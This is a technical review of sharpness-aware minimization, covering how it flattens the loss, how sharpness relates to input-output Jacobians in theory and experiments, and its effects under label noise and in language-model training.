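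They illustrate the difference with a four-dimensional loss, F₁·x₃² + F₂·x₄², where F₁ and F₂ are positive functions of the other two coordinates and F₁ is always larger than F₂. Every point with x₃ = x₄ = 0 is a minimum, with curvatures proportional to F₁ and F₂. Full-batch SAM moved to where F₁ is smallest. SAM applied to one term of the loss at a time moved to where F₁ + F₂ is smallest. Gradient descent on L(w + ε̂) moved to where F₂ is smallest.

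The argument fails for a batch of two or more examples, because the batch's Hessian can then have several non-zero eigenvalues. If two batches have different steepest directions, no single set of weights can have its gradient aligned with both. The gradient-noise account of m-sharpness is based on a different argument, but its conclusion is compatible. In that account, the penalty is close to the trace and grows as the groups get smaller. For batches of 128, the theory most plausibly implies that SAM reduces some mixture of the top eigenvalues and the trace, but nobody has derived the proportions.

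### Flattening without changing the function

The network with two weights shows that λmax can fall with little change in predictions. Let e = w₁w₂ − 1 be the network's error and D = w₁² − w₂² the imbalance between its weights. The gradient of the loss is e·(w₂, w₁). Under gradient descent with very small steps, both squared weights change at the same rate, −2e·w₁w₂, so D stays constant.

SAM takes the gradient at the shifted weights instead. If ẽ is the error there, substituting the shifted weights gives

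dD/dt = −2ρ·(|ẽ|/‖w‖)·D

The imbalance D shrinks unless the error e is exactly zero, in which case the gradient vanishes and SAM's uphill direction is undefined. Close to the valley floor, |ẽ| is about ρ‖w‖, so SAM's bouncing makes D fall at a rate of about 2ρ² however small e becomes.

On the floor itself w₁w₂ = 1, and the formula λmax = w₁² + w₂² becomes

λmax = √(D² + 4)

From (2, 1), where D = 3, gradient descent in tiny steps reaches a minimum with λmax = 3.61. If SAM halves D, λmax falls to 2.5, and at perfect balance it is 2. Since all the minima compute the same function, SAM can remove almost half of λmax without changing any prediction or the input-output Jacobian.

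Li, Zhang and He (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems*, found this tendency in models with two groups of weights that can be rescaled against each other, and found that outliers in the data strengthen it. Cao, Atarashi and Kashima (2025), in *Unpacking the Implicit Norm Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Tensorized Models*, extended it to products of several weight tensors. To first order in ρ, the difference in squared size between factors i and j changes at the rate

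2ρ·(‖gᵢ‖² − ‖gⱼ‖²)/‖g‖

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients for those factors. With two scalar weights, the smaller weight has the larger gradient, so the gap closes. With three or more factors, SAM can widen the overall imbalance if the larger factors also have the larger gradients. In Cao and colleagues' test on a three-factor model, the imbalance fell during training.

### How much does λmax fall in trained networks?

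Foret and colleagues made the first such measurement in 2020, on a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, λmax was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. With SAM, the largest eigenvalue also stood out less from the rest, as its ratio to the fifth largest reached 2.6, compared with 11.4 without SAM. They removed batch normalisation because it makes the Hessian harder to interpret, so the network differed somewhat from those people normally train. They say they trained for 300 steps, but presumably mean epochs, since they show spectra from several epochs.

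Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets Without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, made the comparison at a larger scale. They trained three architectures from scratch on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The architectures were a residual network (ResNet-152), a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), which cuts an image into patches and relates them through attention, and an MLP-Mixer (Mixer-B/16), which mixes information between patches with fully connected layers. They also measured the training loss after adding Gaussian noise to the weights, averaged over 1,000 draws. Subtracting the ordinary training loss from this average gives average-case sharpness. In each cell, the first number is without SAM and the second is with it.

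| Network | λmax | Rise in loss under noise | Training loss | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 179.8 → 42.0 | 1.53 → 1.26 | 0.86 → 0.90 | 78.5% → 79.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 738.8 → 20.9 | 6.01 → 0.14 | 0.65 → 0.82 | 74.6% → 79.9% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 1644.4 → 22.5 | 7.33 → 0.04 | 0.45 → 0.97 | 66.4% → 77.4% |

λmax fell by a factor of 4 in the residual network, 35 in the transformer and 73 in the Mixer, and accuracy rose most where λmax fell most. But the final λmax doesn't rank the three architectures by accuracy. The residual network trained with SAM was twice as sharp as the Mixer trained with SAM and still beat it by nearly two points.

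In the residual network, SAM reduced λmax by 77% but average-case sharpness by only 18%, so most of the flattening there must have been in a few steep directions. In the other two architectures, SAM flattened the loss in nearly all directions.

SAM's networks ended with a higher training loss, more than double in the Mixer's case. Because the second derivative of cross-entropy depends on how confident the predictions are, some of the difference in λmax may come from how closely each network fitted its training data. The balancing seen in the two-weight network can't be the whole explanation either, because flatter minima in that network have smaller weights, whereas Chen and colleagues found that SAM increased the size of the weights. They attribute part of the fall in λmax to fewer neurons firing in the first few layers. An inactive neuron contributes nothing to the output, so small changes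 to its incoming weights don't affect the loss.

Measurements from 2026 show SAM roughly halving λmax, far less than the 24-fold drop of 2020. Chen and Zhou found a λmax of 78.79 with SGD and 36.15 with SAM for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For the same architecture on CIFAR-100, *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) gives 365.78 with SGD and 200.72 with SAM, although it computes the Hessian of the test loss rather than the training loss. The 2020 experiment used a different architecture and training setup and removed batch normalisation, so it isn't possible to say which difference matters most. SAM lowers λmax in each case, but the 24-fold figure is a poor guide to its effect on a standard residual network.

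The choice of eigenvalue summary can also change how methods rank. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, one SAM variant reached a λmax of 192.92, slightly lower than SAM's, but had a higher mean over the fifty largest eigenvalues (55.16 against 52.48). *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) argues more generally that the top eigenvalue doesn't distinguish between geometric kinds of sharpness. It measures the rise in loss under two alternative limits, one on the length of the whole weight change and the other on the spectral norm of the change to each weight matrix. These limits match the neighbourhoods that the two SAM variants it compares search during training.

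A sharpness measure can favour the training method that optimises it, as an experiment by Tiwary and Aananth shows. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with one, two, three or five uphill steps per update, then measured how much a single uphill step of length 0.05 raised the loss. The loss rose by 0.0048 after training with one step and by 0.0081 to 0.0096 after training with more, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 97.4%. They conclude that approximating the worst case more closely leads to sharper solutions. However, one-step SAM trains against exactly this kind of single step, and the error bars are wide (0.0048 ± 0.0027 for one step and 0.0096 ± 0.0034 for two).

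### The flattening happens late in training

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, switched optimisers partway through training to find out when SAM has its effect. They used several architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ρ = 0.05 and the same initial weights and batch order in every run. In one experiment, a wide residual network trained with SGD for 175 epochs and then with SAM for 25 had nearly the same test error as one trained with SAM for all 200. On CIFAR-10, one to five final epochs of SAM were enough. λmax followed the same pattern, dropping steeply as soon as the final phase included any SAM.

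In the reverse order, with SAM for the first 80% of training and SGD for the rest, λmax and test error both stayed well above their levels under full SAM training. λmax at the end of training therefore mostly reflects the optimiser used in the last few epochs.

Zhou and colleagues explain this by stability. SGD can remain at a minimum only if the random kicks from its batches don't push it out, which limits how sharp the minimum can be. For squared loss with a single output, and assuming that gradient noise is strongest in the steep directions, earlier work had put this limit at ‖H‖²_F ≤ S. Here ‖H‖_F is the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, and S is proportional to the batch size and inversely proportional to η². The corresponding condition for unnormalised SAM is

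‖H‖²_F · (1 + (ρ²/η²)·‖H‖²_F/S) ≤ S

If ρ equals η, the largest permitted ‖H‖_F is 21% lower than for SGD, and if ρ is ten times η, it is 69% lower. In standard SAM, ρ/‖g‖ replaces ρ in this condition. This ratio grows as gradients shrink, which may be why SAM acts so strongly near the end of training.

SGD tends to settle close to its own stability limit, so its minimum becomes unstable after the switch to SAM. The training loss then briefly rises exponentially before SAM settles in a flatter part of the same valley. Zhou and colleagues found no rise in loss along the straight line between the SGD and SAM solutions, which is evidence that both lie in the same valley.

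In their toy example, as in the two-weight network, SAM makes the loss flatter without changing the function. The network tanh(v·tanh(u·x)) fits the target 0 at x = 1 whenever v = 0, and the sharpness there is tanh²(u). SAM lowers the sharpness by moving along these solutions towards smaller u, but because v = 0, the network outputs zero for every input whatever the value of u.

### Flat minima that only memorise

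Dinh and colleagues showed that a sharp minimum can generalise well. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) showed that the flattest possible minimum can generalise as badly as any. In their task, each input has d coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian because SAM should minimise it when applied to one example at a time.

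For a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (constants added before the activation), they prove that every flattest solution generalises once the training set is somewhat larger than d. Adding biases to the first layer breaks this guarantee, because the network can then memorise the training set. Each training example gets its own neuron, whose weights point towards that example and whose bias is negative enough to keep it inactive on every other input. The second layer maps each neuron to its example's label. No neuron fires on an unseen input, so the network outputs 0 instead of a label.

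This network is as flat as any that fits the data. When the fit is perfect and the loss is squared error, the trace is twice the average squared length of the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A neuron with activation h and outgoing weight a contributes a²r² + h² to that squared length, where r is the length of the input with a 1 appended for the bias. This contribution is at least 2r·|a·h|, with equality when h = r·|a|. The products a·h must add up to the label, so the squared length is at least 2r for labels of ±1. Reaching this minimum requires only a balance between the layers, as in the two-weight network. Both the memorising network and a four-neuron network that computes the correct rule for every input can satisfy this condition.

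The two solutions have equal traces but very different Jacobians. At a training point, the input-output Jacobian of the correct four-neuron network has norm √2. The memorising network's Jacobian has norm 1/δ, where δ sets how close an input must be to a training example for the neuron to fire. Shrinking δ makes this norm arbitrarily large without changing the trace.

In experiments with d = 30 and 100 training examples, SAM on the network with biases reached a much lower trace than gradient descent with weight decay, but generalised much worse. Its test performance began to worsen after 4,000 epochs. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation gave a similar result.

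Wen and colleagues then added a simplified form of layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden activations for each input to a fixed length. Some of the flattest solutions for this architecture also only memorise the training data, so sharpness gives no reason to expect better generalisation. Yet SAM now generalised almost perfectly. These are small networks on an artificial task, but this result rules out low sharpness as a complete explanation of SAM's success. When solutions that generalise and solutions that only memorise are equally flat, something else in SAM's training dynamics must favour the ones that generalise. Wen and colleagues do not identify it.

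## Why might a flatter loss mean a smaller Jacobian?

The memorising network has the lowest Hessian trace possible for any network that fits its data, yet its input-output Jacobian can be arbitrarily large. A flat loss therefore doesn't guarantee a small Jacobian. MacDonald and colleagues argue that flatness and Jacobian size are still closely related, because the Jacobians of individual layers appear in the loss Hessian.

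### From the Hessian to the layers

Stack the network's outputs on all n training examples into one long vector F(w). The training loss is a cost function applied to F(w). Let P be the parameter-output Jacobian, which holds the derivatives of F with respect to the weights, and let C² be the matrix of second derivatives of the cost with respect to the outputs. Applying the chain rule twice gives

H = PᵀC²P + R

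The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which contains only first derivatives of the network. The remainder R contains the network's second derivatives, each multiplied by a first derivative of the cost. With squared loss, R vanishes at a perfect fit, but it doesn't vanish in general. Earlier experiments had still found that the largest Hessian eigenvalues closely follow those of the Gauss-Newton matrix. MacDonald and colleagues assume this, and their own measurements on VGG-11 and ResNet-18 support it, since the largest eigenvalues of the two matrices were almost always very similar.

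If A = CP, where C is the square root of the matrix C², then the Gauss-Newton matrix is AᵀA, which has one row per weight. Its conjugate AAᵀ has one row per output and the same non-zero eigenvalues, because if AᵀAv = λv, then AAᵀ(Av) = λ(Av). With ten million weights and 1,000 examples in ten classes, AAᵀ has 10,000 rows instead of ten million.

The conjugate matrix also separates neatly by layer. Let Dₗ be the derivative of layer l's output with respect to its own weights, and Jₗ the derivative of that output with respect to the layer's input. A small change to the weights of layer l first alters the output of that layer, through Dₗ, and the later layers then pass the change on through their Jacobians. In a network with L layers,

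AAᵀ = C · [ Σ (J_L ⋯ Jₗ₊₁ Dₗ)(J_L ⋯ Jₗ₊₁ Dₗ)ᵀ ] · C

where the sum runs over l from 1 to L. The input-output Jacobian of the whole network is J_L ⋯ J₂J₁, so the l = 1 term contains all of it except J₁. No term has a negative eigenvalue, so the largest eigenvalue of the sum is at least as large as that of any single term. If the later layers greatly stretch small changes in their inputs, the loss will tend to be sharp.

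### A floor under sharpness

In the network with two weights, f(x) = w₂w₁x, the conjugate matrix for a single example with squared loss is just a number. At x = 1, layer 1 contributes w₂², the squared Jacobian of the layer after it, and layer 2 contributes w₁², the square of the feature it receives. The sum is the familiar λmax = w₁² + w₂². Since (|w₁| − |w₂|)² cannot be negative,

w₁² + w₂² ≥ 2|w₁w₂|

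The right-hand side is twice the size of the Jacobian, so low sharpness limits how large the Jacobian can be. A network with λmax = 2, for example, cannot have a Jacobian above 1. High sharpness does not imply a large Jacobian, though. A λmax of 100 allows any Jacobian up to 50, and the lopsided network (10, 0.1) has a Jacobian of only 1.

The cap also gets tighter with depth. For a chain of L weights multiplied together, the same calculation gives

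λmax = J² · (1/w₁² + … + 1/w_L²) ≥ L · |J|^(2 − 2/L)

With λmax = 20, the Jacobian can reach 10 in a chain of two weights but only about 1.5 in a chain of ten. This fits a result by Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), described in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025). They found that in deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, the sharpness of the flattest minima grows roughly in proportion to depth.

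The layer sum is exact for the Hessian trace of deep linear networks with squared loss. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) shows that, for one example, each layer contributes the squared Frobenius norm of the product of the later weight matrices, times the squared length of the layer's input. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) proves that λmax at a minimum can be arbitrarily high if one weight matrix is small enough. In the chain formula, this corresponds to a single small wₗ, which makes the term J²/wₗ² very large.

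### The ansatz

MacDonald and colleagues propose that, under certain conditions, increasing the input-output Jacobian increases sharpness, and decreasing sharpness decreases the Jacobian. They call this an ansatz, meaning a working assumption. They judge it "intuitively clear" from the layer sum, but they do not claim that it always holds or specify exactly which conditions it needs, and they list its lack of rigour as a limitation of their work.

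The ansatz is a stronger claim than the inequality. Moving the two weights from (10, 0.1) to (3, 3) raises the Jacobian from 1 to 9 but lowers λmax from 100 to 18, and the inequality holds at both points. For the ansatz to predict changes correctly, networks have to stay reasonably close to the inequality's lower bound during training, or at least the other factors in the layer sum have to stay steady.

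MacDonald and colleagues need the stronger claim because they apply it throughout training, and mostly to cross-entropy. They also combine it with a bound on test error in terms of the Jacobian norm to explain why flat minima generalise. They name three factors in the layer sum that can prevent a flatter loss from implying a smaller Jacobian norm.

### The curvature of the cost function

The matrix C multiplies the layer sum on both sides. For squared loss it is constant, but for cross-entropy it shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more confident. With two classes, if the probability of the correct class rose from 0.5 to 0.999 on every example while P stayed the same, the Gauss-Newton matrix would shrink by a factor of 250. The loss would look much flatter, although the logits would be as sensitive to the inputs as before.

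MacDonald and colleagues saw the effect when they varied weight decay in a ResNet-18. Without weight decay, sharpness vanished by the end of training, but the Jacobian norm remained relatively large. Weight decay stops the logits from growing without limit, which keeps C away from zero and leaves the minimum sharper. It also limits the size of the weight matrices, which keeps the Jacobian smaller. The researchers concluded that correlations with a vanishing Hessian were unreliable and used weight decay in all their later comparisons.

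### The parameter derivatives

For a fully connected layer, Dₗ depends on the features the layer receives. Larger features make the loss more sensitive to the weights, even if no layer's Jacobian has changed.

MacDonald and colleagues tried to control sharpness by rescaling the data. Inputs that lie closer together need a steeper function to separate them, so they expected shrinking the inputs to increase both the Jacobian norm and the sharpness. They trained three-layer networks of width 200 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the inputs multiplied by 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5. At 0.5, the Jacobian norm grew most, as expected, but sharpness grew least. This happened with both ReLU and tanh activations. They attribute the mismatch to the features, which were larger for larger inputs.

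The two-weight network behaves the same way. If it must output 1 for an input of size s, the flattest solution has equal weights and a Jacobian of 1/s. The input contributes a factor of s² to the Hessian, so λmax = s²(w₁² + w₂²) = 2s.

| Input size s | Jacobian | λmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 3 |

With the input size included, the inequality becomes |J| ≤ λmax/(2s²), and all three rows satisfy it with equality. Even so, the flattest network has the largest Jacobian. Using the same preprocessing for every network removes this problem at the input, but different training methods can still produce hidden-layer features of different sizes.

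### The missing first layer

The layer sum does not include J₁, the Jacobian of the first layer. The first layer's weights still affect sharpness through the features they produce, but the sum contains only the values of those features at the training points, not how steeply the features change around those points.

The memorising network can therefore have both a flat loss and a large Jacobian. Making a neuron fire in a narrower region requires larger incoming weights, while a more negative bias keeps its activation at the training example unchanged. The Jacobian grows with the incoming weights, but the Hessian trace depends only on the unchanged activation, the input and the outgoing weight.

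A linear model is the extreme case because its only layer is the first. With squared loss, its sharpness depends only on the inputs, however large its Jacobian becomes. MacDonald and colleagues use this to explain earlier experiments in which linear models did not become sharper during training, and very wide networks, which behave almost linearly, sharpened less than narrow ones.

They also tested the effect on a small regression problem, using four-layer networks to fit a curve through eight points. The networks used either ReLU or Gaussian (bell-shaped) activations. With each activation, some networks started from a rapidly varying function ("high frequency") and others from a smooth one ("low frequency"). The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs.

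| Activation and start | Jacobian norm | λmax | First-layer weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, high frequency | 327 ± 183 | 13,518 ± 3,872 | 9.09 ± 0.34 |
| Gaussian, low frequency | 84 ± 49 | 18,354 ± 5,752 | 0.56 ± 0.02 |
| ReLU, high frequency | 122 ± 81 | 14,211 ± 4,767 | 9.61 ± 0.28 |
| ReLU, low frequency | 43 ± 8 | 9,922 ± 3,330 | 9.56 ± 0.16 |

The smoother ReLU networks had lower sharpness, as the ansatz predicts, but the smoother Gaussian networks had higher sharpness. MacDonald and colleagues warn that the spread makes it hard to draw conclusions. The difference in mean λmax is a little over two standard errors for both activations, so the Gaussian result is about as well supported as the ReLU result.

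Their explanation is that the first layer of the smooth Gaussian networks has a very small norm, so the later layers must stretch their input more. Dividing the average Jacobian norm by the average first-layer norm gives a rough lower limit on this stretching. The limit is about 150 for the smooth Gaussian networks and 36 for the other Gaussian networks, which fits the explanation. For ReLU networks, whose first-layer norms are nearly equal, the limit is lower for the smooth networks (4.5) than for the others (12.7).

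MacDonald and colleagues say these three factors explain every exception they found. This helps explain a result afterwards, but it makes the ansatz hard to refute. In the input-scaling experiment, they expected sharpness to follow the Jacobian, found the opposite, and then identified the reason. Without measurements of the three factors, a fall in λmax doesn't show whether the Jacobian has fallen too.

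### Proofs at a perfect fit

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, proved a version of the link for networks with one output. Their argument uses the fact that the first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix W₁. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the product W₁x. Then the gradient with respect to W₁ is gxᵀ, and the gradient with respect to x is W₁ᵀg. Both contain g, so

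‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖) · ‖∇_W₁ f‖

With squared loss and a perfect fit, R is zero, and the Hessian trace equals the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to all the weights. Averaging over the training examples therefore gives

average of ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest ‖x‖²) · tr(H)

Here, squared loss fixes one of the three factors that complicate the ansatz, the curvature of the cost, and the bound explicitly includes the other two, the size of the inputs and the norm of the first layer. These two can change the bound a lot. For example, the two-weight networks (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both have a trace of 100.01 and a Jacobian of 1, but the bound allows a Jacobian of up to about 100 in the first and only 1.00005 in the second.

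Ma and Ying acknowledge that rescaling a ReLU network can make W₁ arbitrarily large without changing the function, but argue that SGD does not find such solutions, because it roughly preserves the balance between adjacent layers. In a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), the norm of W₁ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 iterations and then levelled off, reaching 2.27 after 50,000. Their argument doesn't carry over directly to SAM, which changes the balance between layers.

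This theorem uses the trace, whereas most measurements of SAM use λmax. For a network with one output and n training examples, the Gauss-Newton matrix has at most n non-zero eigenvalues, so the trace can be up to n times λmax. A method could therefore flatten the few sharpest directions and leave the trace and this bound almost unchanged. SAM did something similar in the ImageNet-trained ResNet-152, reducing λmax far more than average-case sharpness.

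Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, extend the bound to networks with several outputs. They also point out that the bound alone cannot explain the strong correlation Ma and Ying found between input gradients and weight gradients across networks trained with different learning rates and batch sizes, because the factor in front of the trace also varies. In some of their experiments, the average Jacobian norm correlated positively with sharpness but negatively with its upper bound. If sharpness falls but ‖W₁‖ grows enough, the bound gets looser. This could matter for SAM, which increased the overall size of the weights in Chen, Hsieh and Gong's ImageNet experiments, although only the first layer's norm enters this bound.

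Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown found a more reliable relationship when they added up the network's sensitivity to the input of every layer, not just the first. This sum correlated positively with its bound throughout. When they trained a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with squared loss, higher learning rates lowered both sharpness and sensitivity. They also found a positive correlation across 181 pretrained vision transformers, after adjusting both quantities for scale. Those models had been trained with cross-entropy, but they calculated sharpness as if the loss were squared error, which avoids the vanishing C. The correlation is therefore not evidence about the cross-entropy Hessian, which most studies of SAM measure.

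Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, prove two related results. One is the first-layer inequality for networks with several outputs. It needs neither a minimum nor a particular loss, but it involves the parameter-output Jacobian and not the Hessian. The other does involve the Hessian, for squared loss near a critical point (a point where the loss gradient is zero):

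(smallest ‖x‖² / ‖W₁‖²) · average of ‖∇ₓℓ‖² ≤ 2 · ℓ_max · tr(H) + smaller terms

Here ℓ is the loss on one example and ℓ_max is its largest value in the training set. MacDonald and colleagues cite this paper and Ma and Ying's as rigorous proofs of the ansatz under special conditions. However, the Hessian result falls short of proving the ansatz because it limits how fast the loss changes with the input, not how fast the network's output changes. With squared loss, ∇ₓℓ is the prediction error times ∇ₓf. As the error goes to zero, both sides of the inequality also go to zero, and the Jacobian can be any size.

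Experiments by Gamba and colleagues are more informative than this theorem. They trained convolutional and residual networks of many widths with cross-entropy, in some cases with up to 20% of the labels randomised. Both the Jacobian norm and the Hessian trace peaked near the smallest width that could fit the training set perfectly, then fell as the networks became wider. The two quantities can therefore move together where the theorem doesn't apply, though width may have affected each one separately.

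### Inequalities that do not need a minimum

Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021), in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*, proved an inequality that includes every layer and holds at any point in training:

‖∇ₓf‖² · Σ (1 + ‖hᵢ‖²)/(‖Wᵢ‖²·‖hᵢ′‖²) ≤ ‖∇_w f‖²

Here hᵢ stands for the features entering layer i, hᵢ′ for their derivative with respect to the network's input, and Wᵢ for the layer's weight matrix. The 1 comes from the bias terms. For the two-weight network, which has no biases, both sides equal λmax. Keeping only the first layer's term gives Ma and Ying's inequality with a bias added. Each further layer adds a positive term, so the full inequality is at least as tight.

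The layer terms are large only while the products ‖Wᵢ‖·‖hᵢ′‖ are small. Dherin and colleagues expect the products to be small early in training and note that they tend to grow later unless something restrains them. SAM's effect on sharpness comes mostly from the last few epochs, when this inequality is likely to be weakest. The inequality also bounds the input gradient only through the parameter gradient, and connecting the parameter gradient to the Hessian again requires a further assumption, such as squared loss and a perfect fit.

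Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, take a different approach and match changes in the weights to changes in the input. If J_w and J_x are the network's Jacobians with respect to the weights and the input, then a weight change Δ and an input change δ have the same effect on the output, to first order, when

J_w·Δ = J_x·δ

Solving for δ shows that an input change of length at most γ·σmax(J_w)/σmin(J_x) can reproduce the effect of any weight change of length up to γ, where σmax and σmin are the largest and smallest singular values. Similarly, a weight change of length at most γ·σmax(J_x)/σmin(J_w) can reproduce the effect of any input change of length up to γ. Together, these bounds form their weight-input duality theorem. In the lopsided two-weight network, the ratio of weight sensitivity to input sensitivity is about 10,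 so a weight change of 0.1 corresponds to an input change of up to 1, compared with only about 0.14 in the balanced network.

The proof makes the strong assumption that the network is linear in both its weights and its inputs, justified partly by the "lazy training" regime, in which the weights hardly move from their starting values. It also needs both Jacobians to have full rank, since otherwise σmin is zero and the corresponding radius is infinite. Yoo and Yoon appeal to Sard's theorem for this, but that theorem is about the outputs a function takes at its critical points and doesn't limit how common those points are. For example, it holds for a constant function, whose Jacobian is zero everywhere. A network with softmax outputs can never meet the full-rank condition, because its outputs always add up to 1.

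Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem does not show that a flatter loss means a smaller Jacobian. If the loss on an example stays low for all weight changes up to length b, the theorem guarantees low loss for input changes up to length b·σmin(J_w)/σmax(J_x). Calculating that limit requires already knowing the Jacobian norm, σmax(J_x). The weight change that matches an input change may also differ between examples, whereas ordinary sharpness applies the same weight change to the whole training set. The closest measure of flatness is therefore m-sharpness with m = 1.

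The same ratio of singular values can also bound the loss's input gradient in terms of its weight gradient. The weight gradient is J_wᵀr and the input gradient is J_xᵀr, where r is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. If J_w has full rank, the input gradient is at most σmax(J_x)/σmin(J_w) times as long as the weight gradient. *Sharpness Aware Surrogate Training for Spiking Neural Networks* (Nicholson, 2026) uses a similar link to explain why SAM might make spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, less sensitive to their inputs. The paper requires the weight Jacobian to be well conditioned at each example, meaning that its smallest singular value is not too small relative to its largest, and presents the link as a testable explanation rather than a guaranteed effect of SAM.

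## Does SAM make a network less sensitive to its inputs?

SAM probably makes image classifiers less sensitive to their inputs, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Apart from MacDonald and colleagues' comparison of regularisers, few experiments have measured the input-output Jacobian of networks trained with SAM. More often, researchers have studied the parameter-output Jacobian, penalties that resemble SAM, or resistance to deliberately misleading inputs.

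### Which part of SAM's gradient protects against wrong labels?

SAM improves accuracy most when some of the training labels are wrong. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, looked for the reason by splitting the gradient of each example's loss into two factors. With two classes, a label t of +1 or −1 and a single output f, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

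t · σ(−t·f) · ∇_w f

where σ is the logistic function. The factor σ(−t·f), which they call the logit scale, is the probability that the network gives to the class opposite to the label. The other factor, ∇_w f, is the parameter-output Jacobian. SAM computes both at the shifted weights w + ε̂.

In a linear model, ∇_w f is the input x, so SAM can act only through the logit scale. If SAM perturbs the weights separately for each example, the factor σ(−t·f) in the gradient becomes σ(−t·f + ρ‖x‖), which gives relatively more weight to examples the model already fits. With ρ‖x‖ = 1, the gradient of an example with t·f = 3 grows by a factor of 2.5, while the gradient of one with t·f = −3 grows by only 3%. Models fit correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones, so the correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient for longer under SAM.

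To test whether this also explains SAM's success in deep networks, Baek and colleagues built two hybrids. L-SAM uses the shifted weights only for the logit scale, and J-SAM uses them only for the parameter-output Jacobian. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels changed at random, using ρ = 0.01 and shifting the weights separately for each example. They compared peak test accuracy, because accuracy falls after the peak as the network memorises the wrong labels.

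| Training method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.48% |
| L-SAM | 54.13% |
| J-SAM | 69.17% |
| SAM | 69.47% |
| SGD with a penalty on last-layer weights and features | 60.8% |

J-SAM kept 98% of SAM's improvement over SGD, and L-SAM kept only 10%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier attributed the improvement to the logit scale. In the ResNet, SAM's logit scale did favour correctly labelled examples, but removing that effect barely reduced accuracy. The sharpness of the final minimum can't explain the improvement either, because accuracy peaks long before the loss converges.

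A two-layer linear network, f = v·Wx, suggests how J-SAM could affect sensitivity to inputs. Baek and colleagues show that J-SAM adds two terms to the ordinary update. The first shrinks the last-layer weights v, and the second shrinks the hidden features Wx. The input-output Jacobian is Wᵀv, so a smaller v reduces it if W stays the same. The second term reduces W's response only to the training inputs, not to directions perpendicular to them.

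Training the ResNet-18 with SAM also reduced the norms of its last-layer weights and final features. Directly penalising these norms recovered about half of SAM's gain under label noise. With clean labels, the penalty added only about 1 point, compared with 8 for SAM, so reducing these norms is only part of what SAM does.

### Lower sharpness through output probabilities

Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, use a similar split to explain why SAM does badly in language modelling. To first order, SAM adds the penalty ρ‖∇L‖ to the loss. The gradient of this penalty is ρHĝ, where ĝ is the loss gradient scaled to length 1. Writing the Hessian as the Gauss-Newton matrix plus the remainder R gives

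ρHĝ = ρ·PᵀC²P·ĝ + ρ·R·ĝ

Singh and colleagues call the Gauss-Newton term the logit path and the term with R the functional path. The logit path lowers the penalty by changing the network's outputs, and therefore the derivative of the loss with respect to them. The functional path changes the parameter-output Jacobian P.

Overconfidence in the logits shrinks C, as in MacDonald and colleagues' run without weight decay, so sharpness can fall even if the function is no simpler and the confident answers are wrong.

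Singh and colleagues measured the logit and functional terms while training transformers with AdamW, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. In vision transformers, the two terms soon became comparable in size. In language models trained on C4, a large collection of web text, the logit term was far larger after the first few steps. The two usually pointed in partly opposite directions, so updates that follow the logit term may even move a language model in the wrong direction for the functional one.

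Their remedy, Functional-SAM, computes P at the shifted weights but takes the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs at the original weights. J-SAM does the same with a separate weight change for each example. Singh and colleagues also tried preconditioning, which rescales the uphill move using the gradient statistics that AdamW already keeps. On a model with 2 million parameters, the evaluation loss was 3.90 with AdamW, 3.91 with SAM, 3.88 with Functional-SAM and 3.86 with preconditioned Functional-SAM. These differences are small, but changing the random seed altered the loss only in about the fourth decimal place.

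For a model with 23.9 million parameters, they measured curvature too.

| Method | Evaluation loss | λmax | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

SAM reduced λmax almost fourfold but had the worst evaluation loss. With 1.2 billion parameters, preconditioned Functional-SAM reached an evaluation loss of 2.61, compared with 2.63 for AdamW, while SAM became numerically unstable. These comparisons use equal numbers of steps, but each Functional-SAM step needs two gradients, so AdamW might close the gap with the same amount of computation.

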